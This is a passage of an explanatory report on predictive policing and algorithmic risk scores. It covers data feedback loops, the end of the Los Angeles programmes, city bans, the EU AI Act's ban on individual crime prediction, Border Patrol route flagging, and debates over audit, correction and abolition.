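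Fraud investigations are more like the patrols in the urn model, because officials find problems only where they look. But a welfare office knows how many of its investigations found nothing, while a crime file has no entry for a patrol that saw no crime. Suppose two groups have 1,000 claimants each, and 10 percent of each group were overpaid. The office picks 150 people at random from the first group and 50 from the second, and finds 15 and 5 overpayments. A model that counts overpayments per claimant will rate the first group as three times as risky, which can start a feedback loop. Dividing by the number of investigations instead gives the correct rate of 10 percent for both groups.

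Rotterdam trained its model on people it had investigated, which is closer to the second method. That helps only if the people investigated are typical of their groups. If officials checked migrants routinely but checked other people only after a tip-off, the others would look riskier than they were. If officials picked out migrants who already seemed suspicious, migrants would look riskier than they were.

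As a partial safeguard, DWP sends employees a random sample of requests that the model rated low risk, mixed in with the flagged ones, and does not tell them which are which. Every kind of request therefore has some chance of being checked, as the correction proposed by Ensign and colleagues requires. But if employees are too quick to refuse one group, the random sample will contain the same bias, because the department treats their decisions as the truth.

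In Allegheny County, the risk tool could create a feedback loop without anyone retraining the model. It counts a family's past contact with child protection, so one report can raise the score for the next, even if the first investigator found nothing wrong. Repeated reports from a hostile neighbour could make a family steadily more likely to get a visit. Investigators do not see the score, which should weaken the loop. The racial gap in investigations was smaller after 2016 than before, but it had begun to widen again by 2019, and nobody has established whether families' longer records of contact were the reason.

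## How did police forces and lawmakers respond?

Within five years of the 2016 critiques, Los Angeles had dropped two prediction programmes and three American cities had banned predictive policing. In 2025 a European Union ban on one kind of personal crime score took effect. Critics of biased data helped bring about these changes, but police chiefs mostly gave other reasons, such as cost and poor records. Forecasting continues in forms that attract less attention, including larger police software packages and a network of cameras that the US Border Patrol uses to pick out drivers.

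### What civil-rights groups asked for

The joint statement of August 2016, signed by 17 groups, appeared about six weeks before Lum and Isaac's study, so the published study cannot have prompted it. The groups made a similar argument about data, warning that forecasts built on police records would "further intensify unwarranted discrepancies in enforcement". The ACLU's *Predictive Policing Today* (2016) gives the full text.

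The groups called for vendors to disclose their data and designs, for independent experts to assess each system before police used it widely, and for ongoing public audits of its effects by race and neighbourhood. They did not ask for a complete ban. They said some vendors were seeking gag clauses, or asking police to spend officers' time resisting public records requests, as a condition of trying a product.

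The US Constitution requires police to have reasonable suspicion about a particular person before stopping them. The groups also argued in their statement that a computer's judgement adds nothing to that suspicion, so an officer could cite the facts that led a program to flag somebody, but not the flag itself.

### Los Angeles drops two programmes

The first programme to end in Los Angeles was Operation LASER, which police began in 2011 to reduce gun and gang violence. One part listed "chronic offenders" for officers to monitor, and another sent extra patrols to hot spots. According to MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can’t measure PredPol’s effect on crime*, nearly $1 million in federal grants had helped pay for its development.

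Police stopped issuing the lists in August 2018, but the public did not find out until March 2019. That month the inspector general, who audits the force, reported that officers had used inconsistent criteria to decide whom to list. In April, protesters filled a meeting of the civilian police commission, and the next day the department ended the rest of LASER. "It was inconsistent. We're pulling back," a spokesman said in the Los Angeles Times article *LAPD ends another data-driven crime program touted to target violent offenders* (2019).

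This only partly reflected problems with algorithms. Human analysts, not computers, had chosen the LASER hot spots. The inspector general criticized the lists because officers applied the rules unevenly, which could also have happened without a computer.

The department kept using PredPol for another year. Courthouse News reported that when Dale Bonner, a police commissioner, asked why the department would not "push the pause button" on the location forecasts while it reviewed them, the chief, Michel Moore, replied that losing PredPol would put officers at a disadvantage. But the inspector general could not tell whether the software had reduced crime, partly because the records of how long officers spent in the areas it flagged were too vague. In October 2019 the department promised to set up a unit to oversee its data programmes and to publish regular reports. The same month, 450 academics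 signed a letter rejecting the thinking behind PredPol's algorithm.

In a memo on 15 April 2020, the LAPD ended its use of PredPol immediately. Moore blamed the pandemic, which had led the mayor to freeze new contracts. He put the cost of continuing at "hundreds of thousands of dollars", according to The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020). Hamid Khan of the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, which had organised the academics' letter, did not believe him and told BuzzFeed News, "This was clearly the community rising up."

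The pandemic probably explains the timing, but not why Moore, who had defended the software months earlier, now considered it expendable. Cancelling PredPol would have been harder if the department had been able to show that it prevented burglaries. Andrew Ferguson, the law professor who had criticised the use of Oakland as an example, thought that after ten years and enough public pressure it was "an easy decision to just pull the plug". The department did not give feedback loops as a reason. The academics' criticism supported a protest campaign, and the department had little to say in reply without evidence of any benefit.

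### Three city bans

Santa Cruz, California, where PredPol had its headquarters, became the first US city to ban predictive policing, in a unanimous council vote on 23 June 2020. The mayor, Justin Cummings, explicitly argued for the ban on the grounds that biased policing produces biased data for the models, according to KQED's *Are California Police Departments Quietly Backing Away from Predictive Policing?*. KQED linked his argument to growing agreement among academics and activists, and quoted Richardson and colleagues' study of dirty data.

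The police chief, Andy Mills, complained instead that officers had used the forecasts "to do purely enforcement". He thought the forecasts might have worked if officers had used them to solve problems with residents. He had suspended the software when he arrived in 2017, so the ban did not change where officers patrolled. The council passed the ban a month after the murder of George Floyd in Minneapolis, at a meeting where it also voted to review other police reforms.

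PredPol supported Santa Cruz's ban. The Los Angeles Times' *Santa Cruz becomes the first U.S. city to ban predictive policing* (2020) reports that the city could allow the technology again if it passed new legislation and found that the technology could not perpetuate bias. Matt Cagle, an ACLU lawyer, called this "ironclad", while PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, said his software already met the conditions. Both could welcome the same text because its effect depends heavily on what counts as bias. No forecast based on crime reports could pass if bias includes differences in how often victims call the police, but PredPol had a reasonable case if it covers only the use of race data and drug arrests.

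New Orleans passed a ban in December 2020 and Oakland did so a few weeks later, according to the digital-rights group EFF. Oakland had never bought PredPol, so police in two of the three cities were not using the tools being banned. Such bans can still matter because they prevent a new police chief from simply signing a contract for such tools.

### PredPol becomes part of a package

PredPol renamed itself Geolitica. MacDonald had already begun to play down forecasting. He told KQED in 2020 that the "predictive" aspect was "only a small part of what we do". In August 2023 Ralph Clark, chief executive of SoundThinking, told investors that his company was negotiating to buy parts of Geolitica and move its customers to SoundThinking's own "patrol management" product. "We have already hired their engineering team," he said. Techdirt's *ShotSpotter Looking To Compound Bad Cop Tech Ideas By Acquiring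 Predictive Policing* (2023) quotes Wired's report on the deal.

SoundThinking's main product is ShotSpotter, a system of microphones that alerts police to possible gunfire. The company had already bought HunchLab, PredPol's old rival, so the two best-known place-based products of 2016 ended up with the same owner. EFF objects that a city that buys one tool from such a company can easily end up with several, without elected officials properly examining each one. For example, a council that votes on a gunshot detector may not realise that it is also getting crime forecasts.

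Combining the products also creates a new problem with data. In 2018 the company said that joining ShotSpotter to HunchLab would let it update forecasts "in real time". Unlike victims' reports, microphones don't depend on residents being willing to call the police, but they can detect gunfire only where a city has installed them. If a city puts microphones in five of its twenty districts, a program that learns from the alerts will find extra gunfire in those five, much as it finds extra drug crime where officers patrol.

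### What the European Union banned

Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act bans selling or using an AI system to predict the risk that a person will commit a crime, if the prediction is based solely on profiling the person or assessing their personality traits and characteristics. The ban does not cover AI that helps a human assess whether someone was involved in a crime, as long as that assessment is "already based on objective and verifiable facts" directly linked to criminal activity.

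Profiling here means the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, including their behaviour, location or movements. The European Commission's *Recital 42*, the part of the law that explains the ban, gives examples of characteristics, such as nationality, place of residence, number of children, level of debt and type of car. It bases the ban on the presumption of innocence, under which the law should judge people on what they have done.

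The word "solely" leaves a large gap. In guidelines published in February 2025, the European Commission says the ban may not apply if a system also takes other things into account, though these must be "real, substantial and meaningful". The guidelines give two examples of police systems that would probably be illegal:

- A program predicts terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status.
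- A program scores children on their risk of future violence or theft, and rates a child as riskier because a sibling or friend has a high score.

A score like COMPAS is harder to classify. Under the guidelines, predictions can be banned when courts use them to decide on pretrial detention. A defendant's past convictions are verifiable facts, but they concern earlier crimes, not the one the score predicts. The Commission wants such cases judged individually. Systems that predict a person's offending but are not banned count as "high-risk" under the law, which imposes duties such as human oversight by trained staff.

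The ban does not cover place-based prediction, because forecasting burglary on a certain street does not involve judging a particular person. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that the guidelines explicitly exclude forecasts of crime in parts of a city. The law firm Freshfields notes an exception if police use the location data to profile somebody. The guidelines describe the high-risk category as also concerning scores about people, so an ordinary hot-spot forecast may fall outside those rules too.

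Lum and Isaac's Oakland forecasts would therefore be legal under this article. That makes sense if the purpose is to protect the presumption of innocence, since forecasting crime in a place doesn't accuse any particular person. But it does little for people who live in an area that police patrol every day because of biased records.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce it since 2 August 2025. About a year after the ban took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum had found no announced enforcement action on any of the practices the law bans. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement by the EU's diplomatic service, gives the new date for stand-alone systems as 2 December 2027. The National Law Review confirms that the delay covers stand-alone systems used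 in law enforcement and that the change took effect on 27 July 2026.

Until then, police forces using personal risk scores that are not banned do not have to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements, though other laws still apply. The Dutch probation service used a score called OxRec about 44,000 times a year to estimate the risk of reoffending. The Commission's guidelines cite OxRec in a footnote to a sentence about the benefits of crime prediction. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, an investigation later found that OxRec had misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases, relied on outdated data and breached privacy law. The justice ministry told the service to change the score or stop using it.

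### The Border Patrol and suspicious routes

In November 2025 the Associated Press revealed that the US Border Patrol was monitoring millions of drivers across the country. According to PBS's *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (2025), cameras record licence plates, and an algorithm flags vehicles based on their origin, destination and route. Agents have stopped and searched drivers as a result, and arrested some of them.

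The Border Patrol's license plate reader program is closer to Chicago's heat list than to PredPol, because it flags particular cars. A driver may not know about the flag and has no way to correct it. Senator Ed Markey wrote to the agency that surveillance on this scale "chills lawful expression and assembly" and demanded details of how the agency used the cameras, according to OPB's *Lawmakers question legality of Border Patrol license plate reader program* (2025).

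Even an accurate algorithm would mostly flag innocent people, because few drivers are smugglers. Suppose the cameras track a million drivers, 100 of whom are smuggling something. If the algorithm flags 90 of the smugglers and only 1 percent of everyone else, it flags 90 guilty drivers and 9,999 innocent ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. If the agency learned which routes were suspicious from its own stops, it could also create a feedback loop, because it would find smuggling only on the routes it already suspected.

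In the EU, a police system that flagged drivers solely because of their movements might count as illegal profiling. But Recital 42 of the AI Act allows customs officers to use known trafficking routes to predict where drugs are, and the Act does not cover systems used only for national security. A border agency could therefore argue that its system is lawful because it looks for goods or protects the country.

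### Audit, publish, correct or abolish?

Los Angeles offers a strong argument for auditing software before police depend on it. After eight years, its police department could not measure PredPol's effect because it had not kept usable records of what officers did with the forecasts. Brian Hofer, the chair of Oakland's privacy commission, complained that cities "fall for the marketing hype" and never demand a cost-benefit analysis. An audit before use would require a city to define success and record where patrols go. It would not catch a feedback loop that takes years to develop, so the civil-rights groups wanted audits to continue for as long as police used a system.

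Publishing data and code lets outsiders check a system without an invitation from the police. ProPublica could examine COMPAS because of Florida's open-records laws, while The Markup could examine PredPol only because of a security lapse. *Evidence of What, for Whom?* (Ziosi and Pruss, 2024) reports interviews with people in Chicago about a published crime-forecasting model. One police officer called the open code "a winner" because it showed he was not hiding anything, but others described limits to publication. One of the model's developers worried that a company could turn the code into a secret product, and an academic researcher with a PhD said they could barely follow how the model reached its conclusions.

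Correcting the input data removes some of the bias while keeping the possible benefits of forecasting. In theory, police can adjust for the crimes their patrols discover, but they need detailed surveys to adjust for crimes that victims never report. The developers of the Chicago model were more pessimistic, writing that "no amount of scrubbing or clever statistical controls" can reliably remove the bias from incident records. Their claim is too strong for crimes that patrols discover, but about right for crimes that police learn about from victims.

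Those who want to abolish predictive policing argue that it can't be fixed, because the records it uses come from an unequal system. "It just cannot be neutral," one Chicagoan with personal experience of the criminal justice system told Ziosi and Pruss. Another argument for abolition is that the trials found little evidence that software does better than a simple map. The main reply is that commanders must still choose where to send patrols, and MacDonald is right that their intuition can be biased too. This reply works better for maps than for lists of people, because a police force has to patrol somewhere but does not have to rank residents who might commit crimes.

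Some of the people Ziosi and Pruss interviewed used "abolition" more broadly, to mean ending society's reliance on police and prisons. They wanted to spend the money on the communities that suffer most from crime. They thought a fairer forecast would only make the existing system look more legitimate.

### Turning prediction on the police

The 2016 statement proposed that police use data to predict which officers might commit misconduct. The groups noted that some forces seemed keener to predict crime by residents, although police misconduct also follows patterns. Wrongly flagging an officer does less harm than wrongly flagging a resident, because the officer gets extra training or support, while the resident may get a visit from armed police.

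In 2022 Rotaru and colleagues at the University of Chicago used crime prediction to examine police forces instead of individual officers. Their article in *Nature Human Behaviour* introduced the Chicago model that Ziosi and Pruss studied. The model used records of violent and property crime to learn how events in one part of the city help predict later events in others. The researchers modelled arrests separately to compare how crime and arrests changed in rich and poor neighbourhoods.

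When crime rose in wealthier areas, arrests there rose too, but in poorer areas arrests fell without a matching fall in crime. Rotaru and colleagues concluded that police with limited resources were prioritising wealthy neighbourhoods, and recommended distributing patrols according to need. They also analysed seven other cities, including Los Angeles and Philadelphia.

This kind of bias differs from the one in Oakland, where the worry was too many patrols in poor areas. Both can exist in the same neighbourhood, since police can make many drug arrests there but solve few robberies. Fogliato and colleagues' figures on violent crime also suggest that crimes against Black victims are less likely to lead to an arrest. But fewer arrests per crime do not prove that police made less effort. Witnesses in poorer areas may be less willing to cooperate, and the incident records are incomplete.

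Ziosi and Pruss asked 18 people, mostly from around Chicago, what they thought of such evidence. Seven came from community organisations, six were researchers and five worked in the public sector, including two police officers. Only eight knew the model directly. Their answers show that people can use the same finding in different ways, but the sample is too small to show how common each view is.

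Several researchers treated the bias as an allocation problem. One said that poor neighbourhoods with high violence were "both over- and under-policed at the same time", and that people there ask for more police. A police officer denied any bias. "We're there because the data says that's where we need to be," he said, and he wanted to use the model to send more officers to Black and Latino neighbourhoods. One of the model's developers, however, did not want police to use it directly to allocate patrols. Community organisers saw the bias as evidence of segregation and decades of underinvestment, which patrols would not fix.

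A study intended partly to hold police to account could also help them justify more policing. Ziosi and Pruss want people affected by imprisonment to have more say in how such evidence is used. This would add knowledge missing from crime records, but it would not produce a single answer because residents also disagree about policing. One organiser said that many older Black residents ask for more police because "it's the only tool they know". But these residents may know the alternatives and still want police protection from violent crime.

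Some Chicago researchers built their own records of the police. One group obtained misconduct data through public-records requests and published it. The group also worked with victims of police violence to train a simple program on residents' complaints. The program found similar complaints from many families, which pointed to tactics that officers shared rather than to individual officers.

Complaints about police have the same weaknesses as crime reports. An officer in an area where residents have given up complaining could look safer than a better-behaved officer elsewhere. Researchers also told Ziosi and Pruss that police tend to record misconduct as the most minor violation available.
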